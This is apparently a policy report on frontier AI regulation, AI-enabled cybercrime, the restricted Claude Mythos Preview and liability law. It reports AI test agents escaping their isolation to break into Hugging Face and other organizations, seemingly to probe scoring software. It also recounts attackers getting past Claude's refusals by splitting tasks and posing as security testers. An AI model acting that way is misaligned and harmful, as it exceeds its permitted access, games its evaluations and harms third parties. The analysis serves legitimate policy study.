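The new checks would take time to start. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the main rules, and large developers would have a year to publish plans and hire auditors. Very large developers could wait until a year after the government licensed the first verifier able to take a client. Even if the government licensed that verifier on the day the licensing rules were due, the wait would end 18 months after the bill became law. By then, the time horizon of leading models would have doubled more than four times if it doubled every four months.

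### The proposals of November 2026

Trahan's revision of 19 November would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal act does, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that it would also expand incident reporting, require developers to disclose any *recursive self-improvement* (using AI to build better AI, with people doing little of the work), and let auditors examine it. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

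The SAFE AI Act came out on the same day, also as an outline. Its sponsors, Democrats Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, want safety plans, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office. States could go further. The outline closely resembles Trahan's revision on these points. Its sponsors are still asking experts for comments on the text.

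Anthropic, one of the companies these laws would cover, has privately given members of Congress a draft bill. The bill also includes safety plans, incident reports and outside evaluators, but it would make it harder for the government to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and every other federal agency would lose the power to suspend a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Requiring a judge's order protects developers from rash or vindictive officials. It also delays action in an emergency, when hours may matter, though courts can issue urgent orders quickly.

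On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that goes further in several respects. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and the government could block models that independent tests found unsafe. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). That wait is half to three-quarters of a four-month doubling time. Representative Casar, whose bill would ban superintelligent AI, replied that slowing down was not enough.

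Amodei's version moves the check earlier. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both let a developer publish its risk report on the day of release, when the company may already have used the model internally for months. The FRONTIER Act would partly cover that period by requiring large developers to send the government a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. But a summary may still arrive months after the company starts using a model.

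### Evidence so far

There is little evidence yet of the laws' effects, mainly because they are so new. SB 53 has applied for eleven months, and the Commission has been able to enforce its rules on these models only since August. One clear change is that a large developer in California now takes a legal risk if it ignores its published safety plan. Some developers had published such plans voluntarily for years. Anthropic issued one specifically for SB 53 in December 2025, just before the law took effect.

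The first widely noticed public allegation of a breach came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's own plan therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developer, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It read the plan as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods, but accepted that the wording was ambiguous.

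The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a model without protections it had told the public it would use, while under OpenAI's reading it had broken no promise. The allegation doesn't establish a violation, but the dispute illustrates the problem in Alder's case, which is that unclear wording favors a developer that writes its own rules.

Developers report incidents to California in confidence, so the public will learn little about them before January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services will start publishing yearly figures, and only in anonymous, combined form. A count of zero could mean that developers had no serious incidents, that their incidents didn't meet California's narrow definition, or that someone failed to report one.

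Researchers also can't judge these laws by the disasters they prevent. Baker Botts observes that the incidents AI companies have disclosed did not cause $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The same was true before SB 53, so another year without such a disaster would be almost no evidence of the law's effect. Researchers could learn more from how often developers postponed a release because their own plan required it, or how often an auditor found that a company had skipped a promised test. SB 53 doesn't require audits, so California will not collect the second figure. The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to describe every material departure from a developer's plan, and developers to publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

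The best-known cost figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. It estimates that displacing state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't show the cost of rules for more powerful AI. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, and very few were about frontier models.

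A safety plan, an audit and a few reports probably cost a frontier developer far less than a delayed release. Amodei says Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model pursue the aims its developers intend). No law required the delay, so it isn't a compliance cost, but it gives an idea of what a law requiring delays might cost developers.

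### The burden on startups

The thresholds in frontier laws largely address opponents' frequent objection that such laws would crush startups. A startup that pays to use another company's model has no duties under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, nor does one that trains small models. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, warns that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most, but Schruers's examples include age checks and data collection, which are subjects for other laws.

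SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count the computing power used in a model's original training run together with any later fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular task. This could leave a small company that downloads and fine-tunes a frontier model unsure whether it has become a frontier developer. Even if it had, it would owe only release reports and incident reports, and lawmakers could easily make that explicit.

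The revenue thresholds can also leave out a developer that has a very powerful model but nothing yet to sell. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no revenue would not be a large developer under SB 53, which has a revenue threshold, or under the FRONTIER Act, which requires both the revenue and the spending. It would still have to report incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety plan or an audit. Anthropic's proposal would cover it, since a developer of very large models would qualify with either $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in research spending. That seems the better design, because a model's danger doesn't depend on whether its developer has customers, and a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford an auditor.

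### Newsom's veto and the models below the threshold

Governor Gavin Newsom made a stronger objection when he vetoed SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, submit to annual audits and refrain from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

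Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, which is an argument for regulating how models are used.

He was right that size is an imperfect guide to danger. In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, freely downloadable models running on the researchers' own computers wrote effective personalized phishing emails. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed computation threshold misses more models of that ability over time. Cheaper chips also bring more companies above the threshold, including some whose models no longer stand out.

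Supporters of computation thresholds reply that a threshold is only meant to decide which developers must check their models for danger. A developer can work out how much computation it will use before training begins, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. A law covering every model that might be dangerous would have to reach thousands of small developers, imposing the burden that startups fear. Legislators could also base duties on what a model can do, but someone would have to test the model first.

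Newsom's later decision suggests that he could accept the threshold. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue. His objection that the old bill left out smaller models therefore applies even more to the new law. SB 53 is also much less strict, with no audits, shutdown requirement or ban on risky releases. A false sense of security may matter less when the law places few burdens on developers, but smaller models are still not covered.

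The EU has a partial remedy, because the Commission can apply the stricter duties to a model below its threshold if the model is comparably capable or influential. The FRONTIER Act would let regulators raise its thresholds but not lower them, even though the bill requires regulators to consider more efficient algorithms. If a model trained with 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, they would have to ask Congress to change the law. The bill's emergency power would not cover that model either, because it applies only to frontier models as the bill defines them.

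### Disclosure without the power to correct

Jacobs argues that under the present system "the companies write their own rules". The criticism fits SB 53, because California can punish a company for breaking its plan but can't order it to write a better one. The law may encourage vague plans, because a company that promises specific tests takes on more legal risk than one that promises only to be careful.

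Disclosure can still change behavior. Customers and investors can compare plans, and journalists can ask why one company skips a test that its rivals perform. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and a written plan gives them specific commitments to cite. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the federal bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill would let any member of the public, including employees, report an incident confidentially, but a company's decision to abandon a promised test might not count as an incident.

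OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law includes a stronger check, a mandatory government evaluation before release, but this may also have little effect in practice. According to Khan, the evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it anyway if the evaluators missed a deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the federal testing center's staff and equipment. Khan adds that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry that would have to be built from nothing.

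The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the official who would have to write the rules, license the verifiers and read the incident reports. The fees from large developers are meant to cover only registration. Americans for Responsible Innovation would have the government do the checking at first, since no independent private market for it exists yet, but that would require even more public staff.

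In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. She praised its auditing provisions in particular but asked for further changes. The auditing provisions would improve on SB 53 if Congress pays people to read the audits.

### Whether the rules favor large companies

Critics also suspect that big developers welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, says both the large developers and safety advocates support disclosure, transparency and outside audits. That support could mean that the rules are sensible, or that they put very little burden on the leading companies.

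Fixed costs are a heavier burden on smaller companies. Suppose that plans, audits and reports cost $10 million a year. A developer that only just qualified as large under the FRONTIER Act, with $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would spend about 3% of its AI budget on them. For one that only just qualified as very large, the same sum would be 0.3%. The bill reduces this disadvantage by requiring only very large developers to use verifiers. The remaining burden seems modest beside the cost of the computers needed to train a frontier model, which keeps out far more competitors than an audit would.

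Licensing could do much more to protect incumbents. Jayapal tries to prevent this by barring any company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, so that chip and cloud companies could not control the developers that depend on them. But her framework would also require every "AI company" worth $1 billion or more to get approval from Congress to operate, and to get it again every ten years, without defining the term. A startup could reach that value long before it had trained a frontier model, and would then have to win a vote in Congress, where its largest rivals already have lobbyists.

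## Is AI cybercrime a present harm or a warning of more powerful systems?

In 2025, victims mentioned AI in only 130 of their complaints to the FBI about cyber-dependent crime, which suggests a small present harm. In September of that year, though, Anthropic caught a group of hackers using its Claude models against about 30 organizations. Breaking into computers is already a crime, so the present-harm approach can rely on existing law against people who use AI to do it. But in 2026, a developer discovered a dangerous ability before anyone had misused it, and an AI system broke into a company's computers without anyone telling it to. The present-harm approach is less useful in cases like these.

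### People who break in with AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A person chose the target, and the system split the attack into small jobs, such as surveying a network or sorting stolen data, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defenses.

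People still approved the main steps, including the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

Only a few of the attempted intrusions succeeded. Claude's output sometimes included passwords that didn't work, or public information labeled as a discovery, so the hackers had to check it. They relied mostly on ordinary, freely available security tools. A state-backed group could presumably have done the same work with more staff, so AI mainly saved labor. If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many attacks. But those percentages come from Anthropic, which named no victims who could confirm them.

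By September 2026 other kinds of attackers were working in the same way, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions with little supervision) checked whether security products could detect its malicious software, and rewrote the software until it went undetected. Defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to recognize their tools, and this kind of rewriting could make that much less effective. In July, Microsoft had described the group's method of attacking hotel Wi-Fi users, which gives part of Anthropic's account some outside support.

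The other main case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. They breached one software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

Anthropic chose its most notable cases, not typical ones, which may be why they seem to conflict with the forum studies, in which ordinary cybercriminals had gained little from AI. A separate analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 may also help explain the difference. About two-thirds of them used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The most dangerous users stood out less for their technical skill than for their ability to organize AI into a larger automated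 operation, which gave them far more than someone gets by only asking a chatbot for a malicious script.

Everyone in these cases who broke into a computer committed a crime under laws that long predate Claude. But American courts will probably never try a hacker who works for the Chinese or Russian state. The harm was present and users caused it, but the most practical remedy was for Anthropic, which developed and ran the model, to close their accounts.

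### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding *vulnerabilities*, software flaws that an attacker could use, and at writing *exploits*, the code that takes advantage of them.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in part of the Firefox browser but produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. That search took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers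 with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

The model gained this ability through general improvements in programming and reasoning, without Anthropic explicitly training it to do so. Only a month earlier, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This is a good example of what Anderljung and colleagues had warned about in 2023, that dangerous abilities might appear unexpectedly. A law that covered only models built for hacking would not have applied to this model.

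*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill with exploits as a primary reason for restricting it. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, and after a general release anyone could have asked it to find them again. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits so they could find and fix flaws first.

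A developer that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it, and outsiders couldn't inspect the unpatched flaws. But Anthropic did pay outside experts to review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Willison (2026), an independent commentator, accepted the case for restriction in a post on the day of the announcement, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

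Better evidence came from the British government's AI Security Institute. The main test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and the Institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

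The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With so few attempts, the rise could be luck, but the newer version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A rule that requires tests only when a developer releases a new model could miss improvements like this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic wasn't the only company whose model could do this.

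The simulations are easier than a real attack on a careful company. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. The Institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but it can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The simulations' limits are less reassuring for a clinic or small town that has nobody monitoring its network at night.

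The Institute also measures an 80% time horizon for cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend. It is unclear by how much, because the Institute had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time.

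In its September 2026 report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos-class models. The restriction and the models' safeguards may have prevented such activity, or Anthropic may have missed it. When Anthropic decided in April to hold the model back, prosecutors had no known crime to charge, and no law required the company to do so.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

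The US government responded with Executive Order 14409. Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that President Trump had been about to sign a nearly identical order in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed the signing after inviting technology executives to the ceremony. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted organizations received it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

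The official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 2, on defense, gave federal agencies 30 days to start strengthening their own systems and to create a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and officials coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also required the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get AI security tools.

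Section 3 concerns developers:

- *Testing.* Agencies had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
- *Early access.* Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days. That period comes before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose.
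- *No licensing.* Nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, permit or advance clearance for a new model.

The threshold depends on what a model can do, which answers part of Governor Newsom's objection to laws based on the size of a training run. But outsiders can't check the threshold because it is classified. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator.

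Reports differ on how voluntary the system is. Breaking Defense (2026) wrote that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's testing. The order tells the NSA to test models but gives it no power to demand unreleased ones from companies. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck said that a voluntary review is the most a president can impose without Congress.

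Section 4 of the executive order follows the present-harm approach. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer, or who uses AI during a break-in to commit another crime. This includes people who send AI agents to steal data, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes. The section relies on existing identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud statutes and creates no new offense. Under Section 5, the order depends on available funds, and nobody can sue the government for failing to carry it out.

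The testing process and the framework were due by 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. An official said in August that the framework was final (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House had still not published it in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) says it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered, and calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing. That could be right if companies believe they would lose government contracts or goodwill by refusing, but outsiders cannot tell while the terms are secret. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the framework could become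 a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

It is also difficult to judge Section 4, because the order doesn't require the Attorney General to report how many prosecutions follow.

### When a laboratory's own agents break in

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what were supposed to be isolated conditions. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked.

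Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. By September the company had revealed a fourth incident, CBS News reported.

These break-ins differ from the espionage campaigns because apparently no person wanted them. To see what the law can do about such cases, suppose that Alder, the invented developer from the discussion of California's law, tests an agent on a simulated network, and an engineer mistakenly leaves an internet connection open. The agent gets out and enters the computers of Birch, a payroll company, which spends $400,000 investigating the break-in and rebuilding its systems.

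The main American computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorization. Prosecutors can't charge the agent, because it isn't a legal person. They can charge a company for what its employees do, but the engineer believed the agent was sealed in, so he didn't intend to enter Birch's computers or anyone else's, and carelessness isn't enough to violate the statute. Prosecutors would have a better argument if Alder's managers had watched the agent escape the week before and simply run the test again, though knowing about a risk is not the same as intending the result. Birch could sue under the same statute, but it would face the same obstacle, because it would have to prove a violation. Section 4 of the executive order doesn't help, because it only gives priority to existing laws.

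Negligence doesn't require intent. Birch would have to show that Alder owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the kind of loss that the law compensates. The open connection is good evidence of carelessness. Alder might once have argued that nobody could have expected an agent to attack a stranger's computers, but the Hugging Face incident made that argument much weaker.

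Birch's harder problem may be that its loss is purely financial. American courts often refuse to compensate such losses in negligence cases when nobody was hurt, no property was damaged and the two sides had no contract. Birch could therefore prove that Alder was careless and still recover little. A patient injured because an agent had disabled a hospital's systems would have a stronger claim. Both would also need Alder's records to show what the agent did, which is one reason mandatory incident reporting matters to victims as well as regulators.

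Responsibility is harder to assign when a customer is involved. Suppose a shop asks Alder's agent to sort out its unpaid invoices, and the agent breaks into a supplier's accounts to do it. a16z's proposed presumption would make the shop responsible unless the fault clearly lay with Alder. But the shop asked for something harmless and can't inspect the model, while Alder can test how its agents behave when they are denied access. The least cost avoider principle therefore favors holding Alder responsible. The laboratory incidents don't require a choice between developer and user, because the developer was also the user.

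Congress or the states could make developers compensate victims whenever their agents break into someone else's system, much as Britain makes banks refund people who are scammed. Victims would no longer have to prove negligence. But developers might then run fewer tests of dangerous abilities, like those that revealed what Mythos Preview could do.

For now, federal officials are looking at existing laws. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC is investigating several AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices, and that a White House task force is considering whether existing liability laws could hold them accountable. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone intended a crime, but it would normally have to show harm to consumers or a misleading claim, and neither is obvious if the only victim is a business like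 Birch. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the task force was created on 4 October and its report is due 120 days later, which is in early February 2027.

The voluntary White House accord of September also addresses the problem, since its signatories promised controls to keep their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. On 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A binding version would be a development rule, because it would govern how companies test and contain their models. Supporters could justify it without forecasting future capabilities, since agents have already broken into other companies' systems.

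### What a restriction costs defenders

Security teams need to find flaws as much as attackers do, so a company that withholds a model from criminals also withholds it from most of their potential victims. Mozilla, for example, fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox after a scan with Opus 4.6, and Mythos then found 271, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. Mozilla believes the technology will shift the advantage towards defenders.

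Excluding so many organizations does less harm than one might expect. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer, and Anthropic chose partners whose software is very widely used. The restriction does more harm to a hospital that depends on a program only a few hospitals use, because nobody in Project Glasswing is likely to check that program. Section 2 of the executive order is partly meant for such organizations.

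Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run but think attackers could have the advantage at first if developers release such models carelessly. An attacker can use a new flaw at once, while a defender has to confirm it, write a patch and distribute it, and customers then have to install it. The patch can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. When Anthropic gave 21 patches for the core of Windows to Mythos Preview, the model built eight complete exploits that would give an ordinary user full control of an unpatched machine. Anthropic's public models could also build exploits from patches, though fewer, when the company switched off their safeguards.

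Mozilla's users benefit from the 271 discoveries only once they update their browsers. Until then, each fix may leave them more exposed. That possibility weakens a16z's claim that AI adds no net risk to computer crime.

Developers can also restrict who uses a model's most dangerous abilities instead of withholding the whole model. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded a program that gives vetted security professionals its most capable models with fewer safeguards, in three tiers of access. This hampers defenders less, provided the vetting works. The hackers Anthropic caught in September 2025 had claimed to be security testers, so developers have to verify what applicants say. But stricter checks would probably shut out some honest defenders, such as volunteers who maintain free software.

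### How long a restriction lasts

Withholding a model is useful only until someone else releases one that is just as capable. Open-weight models matter most here because their developers can't monitor users or recall the model. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading Chinese models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

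The result depends on the test. On short tasks that each need a particular skill, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks and did worse on the long attack, where it fell behind a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best.

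Other evaluators measured different things. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading models in overall ability. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models in tests run by two security companies.

If the Institute's range applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between early August and early November 2026, so the time gained would already have run out. The Institute warns against using its figures this way. Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, and nobody knows whether open-weight developers can repeat it on the same schedule. A ten-month gap, the longest in the 2025 tests, would move the date to February 2027.

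A four-month lead is barely enough time to fix the flaws the model found. Anthropic's policy allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw to the software's makers and publishing the details. For a flaw reported on 7 April, that period ended on 20 August, nearly two weeks after a four-month lead would have run out. A seven-month lead would have left customers another 11 weeks to install the patch. The government's 30 days of early access would take up between a seventh and a quarter of the lead if the developer gave no one else access during that time.

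A restriction might also lengthen the lead by limiting *distillation*, in which developers improve their models by training them on the answers of a better one. If fewer people can use a model, there are fewer answers to copy. Anthropic has accused Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Graphistry, one of the two security companies in the Axios report, suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a product of distillation, but this is unproven and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Restriction doesn't prevent all copying, since Anthropic reported one case of illicit distillation involving its Mythos-class or similarly advanced Fable models.

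Once an open-weight model has these abilities, its developer can do little to stop people from misusing them. Anthropic ended the 2025 espionage campaign by closing the hackers' accounts, but GLM-5.2's developer can't do that to someone who runs the model on their own computers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused the Institute's tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again. Price is unlikely to deter anyone either. The Institute estimates that one long attempt at the simulated attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6.

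## When is it right to regulate before the harm has been shown?

When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had measured a dangerous ability that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had yet misused. Legislators usually have less evidence. They have to decide what to require of developers while the worst harms are still predictions, and the people making them disagree.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable, while evidence on their risks is "slow to emerge" (quoted by the blog barnoldlaw, 2026). Governments can't always wait for perfect evidence, but acting on too little carries its own risks, according to One Giant Leap's summary, *The AI evidence dilemma*. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory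 panel. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry notes on its page about the report, and leaves the choice to governments.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an older version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology early on, but they can't yet foresee what it will do. By the time its effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He recalled that a British royal commission on early motor cars had worried most about the dust they raised from untarred roads. He advised favoring decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong.

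How hard a mistake with AI is to correct depends partly on how the developer releases the model, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Collingridge's advice also applies to the rules themselves, since an agency or licensing system gains staff and supporters who will defend it even if the danger never appears.

### Lawsuits afterwards or rules beforehand

A government that doesn't want to write rules in advance can let victims sue. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful, and officials don't have to work out for it what being careful means. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four things that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules will work better:

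- whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do
- whether victims would actually sue it
- what each system costs to run

The factors on this list apply very differently to a payment scam and a catastrophic AI accident. The caller who used a clone of her grandson's voice to get $8,000 from the Ohio woman understands his own scheme better than any regulator does, which would normally favor lawsuits. But she will probably never find out who he is, and he has probably spent the money. In *Liability for accidents* (2008), Shavell explains that damages should rise with the chance of escaping them. If only one scammer in 100 were made to pay, that scammer would have to owe 100 times the loss, or $800,000, and hardly any of them could pay that.

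Her bank is a much better target for a claim, because it can see that the payment is unusual, it has the money to compensate her, and she knows who it is. Going to court would still be a poor way to settle an $8,000 claim, because the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar victims receive, according to estimates Shavell cites. Britain's refund rule avoids most of that expense by making banks pay without proof of fault (*strict liability*). Australia's scheme is closer to negligence, so somebody has to decide how much care would have been reasonable.

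Suppose that Alder, the invented developer from earlier sections, is worth $50 billion and has trained a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. Two of Shavell's considerations favor lawsuits. Alder knows more about its model than any official (though the model's abilities may surprise Alder too), and courts cost nothing until there is an accident, whereas auditors and inspectors must be paid every year.

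But Alder is worth only $50 billion, so it couldn't pay for $1 trillion in harm. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*. A $600 million precaution that removed a 1% chance of that harm would save society $10 billion on average. It would save Alder only $500 million on average, because Alder can lose no more than it is worth, so Alder has no financial reason to take it. Victims may also have trouble suing, because they would have to prove that Alder's model, and not some other model or a textbook, had enabled the harm.

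Shavell concluded that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints, and a catastrophic AI accident resembles those hazards much more than it resembles an ordinary injury claim. Lawyers who study AI still disagree about how much to rely on regulation rather than lawsuits. In Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung gave lawsuits an important but subsidiary role, and would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. Gabriel Weil replied in a commentary published by LawAI that the core problem is that developers create risks that other people bear, and that liability addresses this directly.

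Weil's point holds for any accident the developer can afford to pay for. Alder's incentives would be about right for a $1 billion accident, but it would ignore 95% of the loss from a $1 trillion accident. Weil has also suggested that courts could award extra damages after a smaller accident if it revealed that the developer had been risking a much larger one. That would help if the smaller accident came first. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier companies jointly liable for whatever one of them couldn't pay, which would also give each a reason to watch its rivals.

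Insurance is another possibility. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) favors strict but limited liability for a narrow set of catastrophic AI accidents, and examines whether insurers could then act as regulators. An insurer that could observe Alder's precautions would charge it less for taking them. But the premium would be hard to set, because such disasters have never happened and there is no claims history to base it on.

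Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further than his earlier article and argues that liability alone creates partly perverse incentives. Society relies on developers to discover the risks of their own models, but a developer that finds a danger has produced evidence for a future plaintiff, so it may prefer not to look. Required testing removes that choice, though it doesn't replace lawsuits. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little about risks and injurers sometimes escape paying.

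### A break-even calculation

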